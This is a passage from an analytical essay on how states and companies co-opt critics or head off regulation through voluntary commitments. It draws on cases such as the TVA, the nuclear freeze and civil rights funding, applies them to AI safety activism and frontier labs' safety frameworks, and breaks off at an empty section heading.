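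None of these laws is mainly about protest. In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed an open letter asking for ways to pace AI development. They were stating a view about policy, which whistleblower law doesn't cover. A separate California law forbids employers to punish workers for their political activity, and it may protect some of the signers better. No one knows yet how much SB 53 has encouraged employees to speak. The attorney general has to start publishing yearly figures on employees' reports in 2027, but a low number could mean either that little is wrong or that people are still afraid.

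## Co-optation: when critics are brought inside

Instead of fighting its critics, a state or firm can co-opt them by giving them recognition, posts or money while leaving the policy they object to largely unchanged. Co-optation is probably the hardest kind of neutralization to prove, because critics who accept such posts or money sometimes do get the policy changed.

### Selznick and the Tennessee Valley Authority

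The sociologist Philip Selznick gave "co-optation" its modern meaning in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). He defined it as taking new people into an organization's leadership or policymaking to avert threats to its stability or survival. His case was the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency that Congress created in 1933 to build dams and develop a poor farming region. Local farm interests were strong enough to cause the agency serious trouble, so it handed much of its agricultural program to the state agricultural colleges. The colleges were close to the Farm Bureau, which mostly spoke for better-off farmers.

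Selznick called this informal co-optation, in which an organization quietly shares real power with people who could hurt it. In formal co-optation, the organization gives people visible positions and some of the work but keeps the decisions for itself. The TVA did this too, with local associations of farmers and citizens who helped carry out its programs.

In the founding study of co-optation, the informal kind let the people brought inside change the TVA substantially. The agency sided with the colleges against another New Deal agency that helped poor tenant farmers, and it backed away from a plan to keep wide strips of land around its reservoirs publicly owned. Anyone who says a company has co-opted its critics therefore needs to show whether the company or the critics changed position.

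Researchers who study protest mostly use the narrower sense, in which the critics get access and the policy survives. Gamson's table lists this outcome as recognition without gains. Co-optation in this sense is easy to confuse with compromise, alliance or a change of mind. Suppose a researcher who has called for a pause in AI development takes a job at a frontier lab. If she stops calling for a pause and the lab delays a model in return, the two sides have compromised. If she works on computer security, which everyone wanted anyway, and still argues for a pause in public, they are allies on one issue. If she drops the demand because of new evidence, and would have done so without the job, she has changed her mind. The lab has co-opted her only if she dropped the demand because of the job and the lab's plans did not change. Outsiders can check the plans and her public statements, but they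 can't easily check her reasons, and she may not be sure of them herself.

Guevara Fino (2025), in *The inner struggle*, reports that some scholars object to the concept of co-optation because using it means judging activists morally, in categories that have little to do with how the activists experience politics. Guevara Fino would rather study morality and authenticity than set them aside. We can tell whether a protest has been neutralized, though, from what happened to the demand, the pressure and the policy, without knowing whether anyone sold out.

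### The stages of co-optation

Patrick Coy and Timothy Hedeen treated co-optation as a gradual process in *A Stage Model of Social Movement Co-optation* (2005). They studied community mediation, which arose in the United States in the late 1970s. Its founders thought the courts were expensive, slow and unresponsive, and wanted trained local volunteers to help neighbors settle disputes themselves. They also cared about social justice and local control.

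Coy and Hedeen's model of co-optation has four stages. First, a movement forms around a criticism of an institution, and the institution starts to engage with it. Second, the institution borrows the movement's language and techniques. Third, it absorbs leaders and participants, and the movement's programs come to serve the institution's goals. Fourth, the authorities regulate what is left, and activists have to decide whether to adapt, resist or start again. In the case of the mediation movement, courts liked mediation because it could clear cases cheaply. Over about 25 years the movement became tied to the court system it had set out to replace, though Coy and Hedeen found that the degree of co-optation varied.

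Coy and Hedeen offered their model for other movements to use in whole or in part, and only some of it fits AI. Frontier labs often talk about safety and employ many people who worry about extinction, which looks like the model's second and third stages. But the order of events is different. Some founders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic worried about dangerous AI before they started their companies, and street protest began only in 2023. Many of the worried people inside the labs were therefore never outside critics whom a company brought in. Some of the best-known outside critics, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at the labs.

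### Jobs, grants, seats and words

Hiring a critic affects the movement even if the critic's opinions don't change. The movement loses that person's time. The new employee owes the company confidentiality and works every day with people who think the company is doing roughly the right thing. Quitting also becomes expensive, especially for someone paid partly in shares.

A group that accepts a grant stays outside the funder's organization but comes to depend on its money. The funder doesn't have to ask for anything, because the group soon learns which projects get renewed. A group can turn down a grant or find a second funder, so its dependence varies with how much of its budget comes from one source and how quickly it could replace the money.

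An advisory seat gives a critic access and a title, but usually no vote. In April 2025, while many California nonprofits were opposing OpenAI's restructuring, the company convened a commission to advise on its charitable work. Its members included Dolores Huerta, a cofounder of the United Farm Workers. The commission could recommend how the nonprofit should serve the public, but it couldn't decide whether the restructuring went ahead. In Selznick's terms this looks like formal co-optation, though the members had not led the opposition and may simply have wanted the nonprofit's money to go to good causes.

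A company can also adopt its critics' language without changing what it does, and people who hear "safety" or "responsibility" may assume that the critics have got their way. Critics can borrow language too. After the Paris AI summit of February 2025, where US Vice President JD Vance disavowed safety as the theme of such meetings, some advocates wanted to relabel AI safety as "AI security". In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, the policy writer Anton Leicht warned that renaming the same agenda would fool nobody, and that advocates who wanted Republican support would have to give up some of their recommendations to get it. A movement that followed this strategic advice might gain influence, or might give up its main demand in return for meetings, and it would be hard to know in advance which.

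### Dividing moderates from radicals

Activists often quote a corporate recipe for splitting a movement, which they attribute to Ronald Duchin of the Washington public relations firm Mongoven, Biscoe & Duchin. Stacy Carter, in *Mongoven, Biscoe & Duchin*, a 2002 article on the firm's work for tobacco companies, summarizes the speech he gave to the US National Cattlemen's Association in 1991. Duchin sorted activists into four types:

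- Radicals want to change the whole system.
- Idealists act from altruism and have nothing to gain personally.
- Realists accept small improvements and will work within the system.
- Opportunists want power, success or attention.

Duchin advised companies to isolate the radicals, turn idealists into realists by persuading them that their campaign harms somebody, and then bring the realists into a compromise. He said that realists "should always receive the highest priority". Under this strategy, once the realists have settled, the radicals lose credibility and the opportunists accept a partial victory.

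Most readers know the speech secondhand. Carter took the account largely from books by John Stauber and Sheldon Rampton, who campaigned against the public relations industry and cited a version in a cattle trade magazine. There is no particular reason to doubt the wording, but the firm's opponents chose the passages that circulate. Duchin was also talking to potential customers, so the speech is better evidence of what the firm was selling than of whether its methods worked.

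Tobacco companies' internal documents, which litigation made public, are stronger evidence that companies bought this sort of advice. R.J. Reynolds paid the firm $14,000 a month in late 1994. According to Carter, the firm kept files on activist leaders' funding and openness to co-optation. Philip Morris, which occasionally hired the firm, began its own plan in 1995 to work with anti-smoking groups it considered moderate and make the rest look like prohibitionists. A company strategist suggested offering to fund local work against youth smoking. Philip Morris could then advertise the partnership if a group accepted, or question the group's motives if it refused.

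Jack Mongoven had earlier worked for Nestlé, which faced a boycott over its marketing of infant formula in poor countries. Nestlé recruited friendly organizations and set up an audit commission that included former boycotters. Carter writes that this thwarted the boycott. But the organizers suspended it in 1984 after Nestlé agreed to follow an international marketing code, which was close to what they had asked for. They relaunched it in 1988 because they believed the company was breaking its promise. This looks more like a disputed compromise than a simple case of divide and conquer, and the division wasn't permanent.

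No evidence has emerged that a frontier lab has used this strategy on AI protest groups. Their best-known split, between PauseAI and the founders of Stop AI, was over whether to break the law and happened without a company's help.

### The nuclear freeze

The American campaign against nuclear weapons in the early 1980s had one clear demand and enormous support, but the government never accepted the demand. In 1980, Randall Forsberg, a young defense researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union agree to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Nearly all peace groups supported the idea, as did mainstream religious, professional and labor organizations (Wittner, *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*). The Foreign Policy Association (2012) puts attendance at one million for the June 12, 1982 rally in New York's Central Park, the largest peace demonstration in US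 history. That November, voters approved freeze measures in eight of the nine states that had them on the ballot.

The sociologist David Meyer, in *How to Save the World*, traces the growth to experts who turned to the public for help after losing the argument inside the government. Usually, specialists who disagree about nuclear policy trust officials to listen to them, and the public pays little attention. But under President Reagan, arms control had stalled, and officials spoke early on of being able to "prevail" in a nuclear exchange.

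Politicians then took up the cause. Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a freeze resolution in March 1982, and a House version lost by two votes in August. The House passed one in May 1983 by 278 to 149, but weeks of amendments had weakened it. Under one amendment, the freeze would lapse unless the two countries agreed on reductions within a set time. The resolution was nonbinding, and members could vote for it as a real halt to the arms race or as a general endorsement of arms control. Later that month the House voted to release money for the MX, a new missile that a freeze would have stopped. The Senate rejected the freeze in the fall.

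Reagan never accepted a nuclear freeze, but his administration opened talks on long-range weapons in Geneva in late June 1982. Meyer credits the freeze movement with pushing Reagan to call nuclear war "unwinnable" and "unthinkable". Internal documents show the White House took the campaign seriously as a political threat.

Meyer attributes the decline to a tendency for protest to shrink once institutions appear able to manage a problem, even if they haven't solved it. Broad movements unite around simple demands. When officials start negotiating and moderate their language, some supporters stop seeing marches as urgent, and the coalition gets harder to hold together. Meyer argues that governments have long used arms control to manage opposition at home as well as weapons abroad. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 followed a large international movement against testing. It ended tests in the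 atmosphere, but the number of tests then rose.

Meyer's earlier article, *Institutionalizing Dissent* (1993), uses the nuclear freeze campaign to examine how US political institutions cope with dissident movements, and connects their methods to James Madison. Madison helped design a system that gives factions many places to be heard and makes it hard for any of them to win outright. The freeze campaign got hearings, sponsors and roll-call votes, which took up its time, and its proposal became part of the 1984 Democratic platform.

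The timing does not fully fit this account. In late 1983 NATO began placing new missiles in Europe, and the Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks. If the talks alone had kept people at home, protests should have grown again after they collapsed, but the movement kept declining. Reagan's calmer language may have been enough to keep people at home, or the campaign may by then have been too committed to electing a Democrat to return to the streets. Reagan won 49 states in 1984, and the freeze lost its most obvious route to becoming policy.

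Other explanations put more weight on the movement itself. One is fatigue, though Meyer thinks this leaves out how the movement and the government interacted. Another is that the campaign was too polite. It prided itself on avoiding the excesses of the 1960s and had no militant wing, so politicians could offer it a gesture without fearing more disruptive protest. Research on radical flanks makes this plausible, but there is no way to test whether a more militant freeze campaign would have fared better in the 1980s.

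Wittner and others don't think the movement was defeated. Cortright, who led the peace group SANE at the time, counts stopping the MX and halting nuclear tests among its legislative victories in *Peace Movements and Policy* (2024). Congress did limit the MX to 50 missiles, half of what Reagan wanted, and the United States last tested a nuclear weapon in 1992. Meyer also believes that the return to arms control gave the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev room for reforms that helped end the Cold War.

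Most of these gains came after the movement had shrunk, so they can't explain why it shrank. The freeze campaign seems to have been largely neutralized by 1984, when its demand was unmet and its supporters were drifting away, but it may still have contributed to later policies that met much of that demand. It would have looked co-opted in 1985 but might have looked like a success by 1992. AI groups founded in 2023 and 2024 are still in the early period when such judgments are least reliable.

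### What donors did to the civil rights movement

Outside money can direct a movement even if the donor sympathizes with it. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert (1986) compared foundation and other elite funding for Black civil rights organizations with newspaper records of protest. According to *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of University of Wisconsin lecture notes that summarizes their results, the funding followed the protests. Donors favored moderate organizations, especially after the mid-1960s, and this made the organizations they funded more moderate. Funding fell after 1973, when disruption had already declined.

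But the same study found that some donors knowingly supported militant groups, apparently to help them. The money also didn't seem to distract the wider movement from the more militant Black Power agenda. Donors can change the mix of organizations without controlling what activists outside them do.

Herbert Haines (1984) studied funding for the same movement and concluded that radicals had helped moderates raise money. Donations to moderate groups rose between 1950 and 1970 as other groups became more militant. When donors fund moderates because radicals frighten them, they are channeling the movement, but the moderates are also benefiting from the radicals. If the radicals then fade, the moderates may lose that money, which fits what Jenkins and Eckert saw after 1973.

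The political scientist Megan Ming Francis (2019) found an earlier and more specific example in the NAACP, the leading civil rights organization. She argues that in the 1920s, when the NAACP was campaigning hard against lynching and mob violence, a left-wing foundation called the Garland Fund used its grants to shift the organization's attention toward education. She calls this "movement capture". The historian John Fabian Witt disputes how much control the fund had. James Weldon Johnson, who ran the NAACP for most of the decade, was also on the fund's board, so the influence went both ways. The legal campaign that followed eventually led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against segregated schools. This historic gain doesn't refute Francis, because her question is what the NAACP would have done about violence if it had funded itself.

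In AI safety, the largest donor has long been Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy. It has mostly funded research and policy work, with much less going to street protest. Its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was also an early investor in Anthropic. That makes channeling possible, but the foundation's preference for research predates Anthropic, and the Future of Life Institute has been willing to fund PauseAI.

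### Have the labs co-opted AI safety?

Critics of the labs often say that they have absorbed the people who should be opposing them. As an argument about neutralization, this needs three premises:

1. Frontier labs employ and fund a large share of the people who work on AI safety.
2. This softens what those people demand.
3. Softer demands reduce the outside pressure on the labs.

It is hard to dispute that AI labs have hired people from the safety community, though nobody has a reliable count. A group who had left OpenAI partly over safety founded Anthropic in 2021, and the company has since hired many safety researchers. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's team on controlling superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken a back seat to products, and joined Anthropic within weeks. Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in 2025. The labs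 also pay outsiders. In fall 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint fund for safety research with several philanthropies, and that December OpenAI announced $10 million in safety research grants.

In 2017, money went the other way when Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million and Karnofsky joined the lab's board. The foundation was trying to influence OpenAI, so this was closer to how farm interests influenced the TVA.

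The second premise is harder to establish. Lab employees generally ask for less than protesters. Their open letter of July 2026 sought ways to pace AI development, not the pause that PauseAI wants. But people who want all the labs to stop are less likely to apply for jobs there, so this difference would exist even if working at a lab changed nobody's mind. A better test would follow the same people over time. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in 2025, wrote publicly when he moved that the technology had a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, but he is only one person. A survey of a few hundred researchers before and after they took lab jobs would be much more useful.

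The best evidence that bringing critics inside can quiet them is that some former OpenAI employees kept silent until the company released them from their exit agreements. They may not have changed their minds, but their silence may affect a movement much as a change of mind would, because legislators can't respond to objections they don't hear.

Political donations suggest that people who work in the AI industry don't always go silent. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the political money around AI, reports that industry employees helped fund Guardrails Alliance, a group that says it wants to "make AI money politically toxic". Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI also gave to Dream NYC, which supports candidates who favor safety rules, and Anthropic itself gave $40 million to a pro-regulation nonprofit. Some of these donors paid for attacks on their own industry's political allies. But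 they mostly supported regulation that would let the labs continue, so the donations don't show that people still call for a pause after taking a job at a lab.

The third premise seems to be the weakest. Meyer's work on the freeze gives a reason to believe it, since reassuring signs from inside an institution can lead people to stop protesting. A legislator who hears that a lab has a hundred safety researchers may also feel less need to act. Yet the protests in San Francisco and London kept growing in 2026, and insiders have sometimes added to the pressure. The warnings in the "right to warn" letter carried weight because its signers had worked at the labs, and protesters still quote the extinction statement that the labs' chief executives signed in 2023.

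Leicht offers another explanation for the movement's limited influence. He argues that AI safety started as an elite project and deliberately did little to win over the public. This worked well in 2023, because politicians knew they didn't understand AI and wanted experts to explain it. By 2025 they thought they understood it, and they could see that few voters ranked AI safety among their priorities. On this account, the movement's own early choice weakened it, and the labs benefited without needing to co-opt anyone.

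The labs' defenders reply that insiders have changed what the labs do. Leading labs now test models for dangerous capabilities before releasing them and have written safety policies that require stronger precautions for more capable models. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards against its use in making biological and chemical weapons, because it couldn't rule out that the model would help. Safety staff designed these measures, and it is hard to believe that the companies would have adopted the same ones at the same time without that staff. Fear of lawsuits and regulation probably helped too. These measures are a gain for a group that asked for testing and safeguards, but PauseAI can accept all of this and still object that the labs kept building models.

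Insiders have had less success when they tried to overrule a company's leadership. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Several directors had close ties to the AI safety community. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, Altman was back within five days, and most of the board left. The dispute wasn't simply about safety, and the directors explained their decision badly. Even so, it showed that a board seat with formal power may give insiders little influence if the investors and staff want something else.

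This evidence suggests that the labs have absorbed a lot of talent and probably muted some criticism, but haven't stopped outside pressure from growing. The effect may be larger among researchers and policy experts, whom the labs hire, than among people who join marches. If so, a protest movement with plenty of volunteers could still lack people who can tell a parliamentary committee exactly what is wrong with a lab's safety case.

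### Government AI institutes

Governments have also brought safety advocates inside. Leicht traces the UK AI Safety Institute to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's repeated meetings with prominent advocates in 2023, and counts it among the movement's most notable early successes. The United States soon set up its own institute. Paul Christiano, who had led safety research at OpenAI, became its head of AI safety in 2024. The two institutes could test models that companies chose to share but could not stop a release.

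Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said it would focus on crime and national security, not bias or free speech. The institute still studied how people might lose control of AI systems, so the change affected PauseAI's concerns less than those of people worried about discrimination. The American change went further. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and presented this as a break with excessive regulation. The center kept testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, but its new duties included defending American technology against burdensome foreign rules.

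Critics could describe this as absorption in two steps. Advocates put their people and credibility into a public body, and a later government decided what the body was for. The institutes also resemble the arms control agencies Meyer describes, whose officials kept arms control under discussion inside government while the weapons programs continued. But most of the advocates who helped create the institutes had wanted testing bodies and got them, which is a gain by their own standard. The politicians who changed the institutes' missions were mostly not the ones who had invited the advocates in, so it would be wrong to read the sequence as a plan.

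The institutes have also helped protesters. PauseAI UK's 2025 campaign against Google DeepMind was effective largely because an official tester existed and the company had left it out. In December 2025, the UK institute reported that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested, a finding that offers the public little reassurance. An institute would better fit the definition of co-optation if legislators began citing its existence as a reason not to pass binding rules.

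### Company grants to nonprofits

In July 2025, shortly after its commission reported, OpenAI announced a $50 million fund for nonprofits and community groups. It subpoenaed critics in August, opened applications for the fund in September, and completed its restructuring in October. Opponents of the restructuring saw the fund as an attempt to win over the nonprofit sector while state officials were still deciding. In December, the company's foundation gave about $40 million to more than 200 organizations.

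Most recipients were local groups that had never campaigned on AI, so there was little criticism to buy off. The grants were also unrestricted, which leaves recipients freer than project funding does. A more realistic worry is that the grants will make some groups hesitate to join a later campaign against OpenAI. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by comparing how often recipients and the many applicants the fund rejected sign letters or testify about OpenAI over the next few years. The foundation presumably chose some recipients because they already seemed friendly, so the comparison would have to account for what each group had said before it applied.

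Grants to safety researchers raise the opposite problem, because the recipients have expertise that the labs' critics need. Anthropic has contributed to the Alignment Project, a research fund run by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute, a public body, chooses the projects, which puts some distance between Anthropic and the researchers it funds. Donations from lab staff lack that separation. Anthropic's cofounders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company's stock market debut in November 2026 made it easier for them and their employees to sell shares and donate the proceeds. Some of that money will probably go to organizations that want stricter rules for AI. Those organizations would depend on people who became rich from a frontier lab, and it will matter a good deal whether any of the money reaches groups that want the lab to stop.

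## Voluntary commitments that head off regulation

A company can respond to protest with smaller changes than the protesters want, such as publishing a safety policy or letting outsiders test its models. Forestalling means taking a voluntary or weak step that reduces demand for a law so much that no stronger one follows. Unlike co-optation, forestalling leaves the critics outside and changes the policy they object to, so they may gain something worthwhile even without the law.

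### Why firms give ground

Most protests do a company little direct damage, but companies may concede because protests worry investors. The sociologists Brayden King and Sarah Soule studied 342 protests against US companies between 1962 and 1990, all reported in the *New York Times*. Over 26 days around the protest, share prices ended up about 1% lower than the companies' past performance and the wider market would have predicted.

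Falls were about four to five and a half percentage points larger after protests over labor or consumer issues than after other protests. Each extra paragraph of coverage in the *Times* was associated with a further fall of a tenth of a percent. To the researchers' surprise, neither the size of the crowd nor an accompanying boycott made a statistically significant difference. Companies that had been in the news a lot during the previous year lost less, probably because investors had already formed opinions of them.

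The average effect is less certain than it sounds. The 26-day window began 20 days before the protest, and protesters tended to pick companies that were already performing badly. When King and Soule left out protests that coincided with other major company news, the fall shrank to 0.4%. Frontier labs also get a great deal of press coverage, and extinction is neither a labor nor a consumer issue in the usual sense. On this evidence, an AI company's investors should worry more about a protest over layoffs than one over extinction risk.

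A company that fears for its reputation can also respond without conceding anything. In *Keeping up Appearances*, McDonnell and King (2013) examined 221 boycotts announced against publicly traded firms between 1990 and 2005. They matched each target with a similar firm that was not being boycotted, and counted both firms' press releases about their good works, such as charity, environmental protection or support for the arts. After a boycott began, the number of these releases from targets rose by more than half relative to the matched firms. Each additional newspaper article about the boycott raised it by another 12%.

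These claims generally avoided the subject of the boycott. They did not get longer, and firms did not pledge more money in them than before. McDonnell and King concluded that firms were diluting the criticism with good news instead of answering it. A lab does the same thing if it responds to accusations of racing toward dangerous systems by announcing a grant for medical research. A lab that lets an outside body test its next model before release gives up some control over its schedule. Forestalling regulation usually takes a concession like this, because legislators and campaigners who know the subject are harder to distract than newspaper readers.

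### A simple model of forestalling

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) compares a political campaign to a new firm entering a market. Entry is expensive, and an established firm can sometimes deter a newcomer by making entry less attractive. Similarly, a company can deter a campaign by giving people part of what they want in advance.

The version here is a simplified illustration with invented numbers, not their full model. Suppose activists value the rule they want at R and the company's voluntary step at v. If they campaign, they win with probability p, and organizing costs them c whether they win or lose. Winning replaces v with R, so it gains them R − v. The campaign is worth starting only if

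p(R − v) > c

The smallest step that stops it is therefore v = R − c/p.

Suppose a successful campaign would gain activists R = 10, has a probability p = 0.8 of succeeding, and costs c = 4 to organize. If the company does nothing, activists campaign because their expected gain of 8 exceeds the cost. If the company takes a step worth 5, a successful campaign can gain them only another 5. Their expected gain falls to 0.8 × 5 = 4, which no longer exceeds the cost, so they don't campaign. If organizing costs 6 instead of 4, a step worth only 2.5 is enough to prevent the campaign, because the expected gain is then 0.8 × 7.5 = 6.

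| Situation | Chance of winning (p) | Cost of organizing (c) | Smallest step that stops the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 4 | 5 |
| Organizing costs more | 0.8 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Winning is less likely | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Activists expect the company to keep its promise 60% of the time | 0.8 | 4 | 8.3 |

Anything that makes campaigning harder for activists reduces the concession a company has to offer. A subpoena that takes up a small group's summer, or a dispute that leaves it without insurance, could halve that concession, even if nobody at the company planned it. Spending money to defeat a bill has a similar effect, because it lowers p. A company that combines pressure with concessions can therefore concede less than one that relies on concessions alone.

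Distrust has the opposite effect. If activists expect the company to keep a promise only 60% of the time, the promise is worth 0.6v to them, so v has to rise from 5 to about 8.3 for the promise to be worth 5. At 50%, the company has to promise the entire rule, and below 50% no promise is enough. Groups like The Midas Project, which publicizes broken promises, can therefore increase how much a company has to promise. For example, OpenAI promised in 2023 to give a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to its team on controlling superhuman AI, but *Fortune* later reported that the team never got it.

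The activists in this example are better off when the company's voluntary step forestalls their campaign. They get 5 without having to organize anything, whereas campaigning would bring an expected net gain of 8 − 4, or 4. The company also does better, because it gives up 5 instead of an expected 8. Whether a real case works out this well depends on some assumptions that fit AI badly.

The example assumes that half a rule is worth half as much as a whole one, but this may not be true of safety rules. If a model can escape its developer's control, a rule that would catch only some dangerous models might be worth very little. Someone in PauseAI who thinks this way would see almost no value in most voluntary steps and keep campaigning, while a group that mainly wants transparency might be satisfied. A concession can therefore split a movement without anyone intending it to. Campaigners are also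 a tiny fraction of the people a law would protect, so an exhausted group of 20 volunteers may reasonably accept a step that leaves everyone else worse off than the law would have.

The example also ends after one round, whereas real companies can withdraw the step once the campaign is over, and the activists would have to incur c again to restart it. Egorov and Harstad model a longer game in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, where the meaning of self-regulation depends on whether a government might step in. If no regulator exists, activists boycott a firm to make it regulate itself, and they are glad when it does. When there is a regulator, the firm regulates itself to prevent a law, and activists keep up the boycott to get one. The same safety policy could therefore be a victory for activists where the legislature will never act and a setback where a bill is close to passing.

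### Evidence that it works

Maxwell and colleagues tested part of their theory on releases of toxic chemicals. They took growing membership in conservation groups as a sign that regulation was becoming more likely, and found that firms cut their releases more where membership had grown. This supports the idea that firms act when they feel threatened, but it doesn't show that the cuts headed off any laws. Firms with many environmentalists living nearby may also have had other reasons to clean up.

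The other half of the theory is that voluntary steps reduce demand for a law. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments on three groups that often push for environmental rules: voters, government officials, and activists reached with help from the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group. Participants learned about voluntary programs in which companies limited their environmental harm, and the researchers then measured how much participants still wanted the government to regulate.

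Relatively modest programs made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter rules. The result for activists is the most surprising, since one would expect them to be the hardest to satisfy. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined, which makes sense because one firm's promise, unlike a law, doesn't bind its competitors.

These experiments are the most direct evidence that forestalling can work, and they suggest that AI campaigners should worry most about a modest step that every lab accepts. But they measured opinions, which aren't the same as lobbying. Outside a survey, other campaigners would be telling these people that the program was a sham. People may also feel differently about a program that leaves a small chance of killing everyone than about one that cuts pollution by less than a law would.

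### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made the first big set of voluntary AI commitments to President Biden's White House. They promised to have outsiders test their models before release, to protect the models from theft and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. Eight more companies joined in September. According to the text, the companies intended the commitments to last only until regulation covering roughly the same issues came into force.

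Demand for a law was fairly high at the time. Sam Altman had told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that the government should consider licensing the most capable models. The voluntary commitments don't seem to have satisfied the White House, because in October Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and Congress still hadn't passed a general AI safety law by then. Most bills fail in Congress, so the commitments probably explain little of its inaction.

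Companies' record of keeping their voluntary commitments was patchy. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept their promises. The average score was a little over half overall, but only 17% for protecting models from theft. A low score could mean that a company was securing its models without publicizing it, which is sensible security practice, but campaigners deciding whether to trust the next promise can see only the public evidence.

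The Seoul commitments of May 2024 went further. Sixteen companies from several countries, including China, promised to publish safety frameworks by the next AI summit, in February 2025. Each framework would define which risks were intolerable, and the company would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level. This amounts to a conditional pause, although each company would set its own limits and decide whether it had crossed them. About a dozen published something around the deadline.

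PauseAI UK's 2025 letter about Google DeepMind relied on the promises the company had made in Seoul, so in this case a voluntary commitment led to pressure on the company. Voluntary commitments also helped shape California's SB 53, which made the frameworks a legal duty. That would not have happened if the voluntary versions had removed the demand for regulation. But the law lets companies decide most of what their frameworks contain, and change them as long as they publish their reasons. Basing a bill on what companies already do may help legislators pass it, but may also make it harder for them to require much more.

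### How the safety frameworks changed

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, before the Seoul summit. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. All three tie stronger safeguards to the results of capability tests. Later versions kept this basic design, which led to extra safeguards on Claude Opus 4.

Promises to stop have fared worse. Anthropic originally said it would pause training if its safety measures couldn't keep up with what its models could do. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause regardless of what its competitors did. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping while others raced ahead wouldn't help anyone. The revised policy added regular public reports on risk, some with outside review, and separately listed the measures Anthropic thought the whole industry should take.

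OpenAI made a smaller change in the same direction in April 2025. It said it might relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but that it would first confirm that the danger had changed and say so publicly. It also dropped mass persuasion from the risks its framework tracks and said it would address it through other policies. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025.

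Kaplan makes a serious argument that if the most careful lab stops and the others don't, the least careful ones will end up building the most capable systems. But this was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. Anyone who opposed a law then because the labs had already agreed to stop if necessary gave up a chance at legislation in exchange for a promise that lasted about two and a half years.

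The forestalling model offers another explanation, because a fall in p reduces the step a company needs to take. The labs made their strongest promises in 2023 and 2024, when regulation looked likely, and weakened them after January 2025, when the new US administration had made federal regulation much less likely. But competition between the labs also grew fiercer over this period, so either explanation fits the timing. The two would be easier to tell apart if the labs strengthened their promises again when the threat of regulation returned, while competition stayed as fierce, and something like that began in the second half of 2026.

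### Calls to slow down

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter from AI company employees, asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research. The letter wasn't a company commitment, and the signers had no power to make one. It also called for government action, so it was probably not meant to head off regulation. A legislator could still use it to argue that even worried insiders want tools for slowing down and not a pause. On balance, it seems more likely to have added to the pressure on the labs, as the "right to warn" letter did.

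By September the threat of a law was greater than it had been for years. LaCasse (2026) reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that senators from both parties were negotiating a safety bill. LaCasse's sources said the senators were motivated mainly by the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that the race to build self-improving models could end in human extinction. Senator Bernie Sanders was planning a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development more broadly. Another senator was preparing to investigate OpenAI's part in a July cyberattack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

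OpenAI responded on September 9 by announcing that it was lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. It also said it would work with other labs on "industry-led standards", and on global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities". Of the three, the industry standards look the most like a way to head off regulation, especially if every large lab joins. The mandatory requirements are harder to judge without knowing what OpenAI would accept.

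A few days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Amodei urged companies to slow down because models were improving faster than the safeguards and rules around them. Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably. Neither the essay nor the responses committed anyone to a date or a measurable slowdown, so campaigners had no easy way to tell whether the companies had slowed down.

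Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives are driving a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry police itself. Karpf also points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A leading company that persuades its rivals to slow down with it keeps its lead. This is a good reason for someone other than Amodei to write the rules, but a weaker reason to think the proposal is insincere or wrong, because the leading company's slowdown would also make the most difference.

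In August the White House shared the outline of a voluntary framework for AI security with a handful of companies, but not with the public. More than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked for the details, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to get them, LaCasse reports. A secret agreement is a poor way to calm campaigners, because they can't estimate v. It might do more to reassure members of Congress, if officials can tell them privately that the problem is under control.

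California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more AI safety laws that fall, one to create independent bodies that assess new frontier models and the other to set up a register of AI auditors. The labs' promises, whatever their effect in Washington, had not removed the demand for rules in California, where most of the labs are based. Neither law requires developers to be able to shut a model down, which the vetoed SB 1047 would have required.

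### Anthropic's leaked bill

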